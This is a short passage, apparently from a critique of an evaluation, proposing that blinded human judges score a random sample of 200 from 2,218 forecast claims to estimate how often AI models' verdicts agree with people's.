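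People could fix much of this without reading all 2,218 claims. They could remove everything that isn't a forecast, merge the repetitions, and have judges score a random 200 of the remaining claims without seeing the models' verdicts. If the judges agreed with the models on 85 percent of the sample, the rate of agreement across all the remaining claims would probably be between 80 and 90 percent, and readers would know roughly how far to trust the models' other verdicts.
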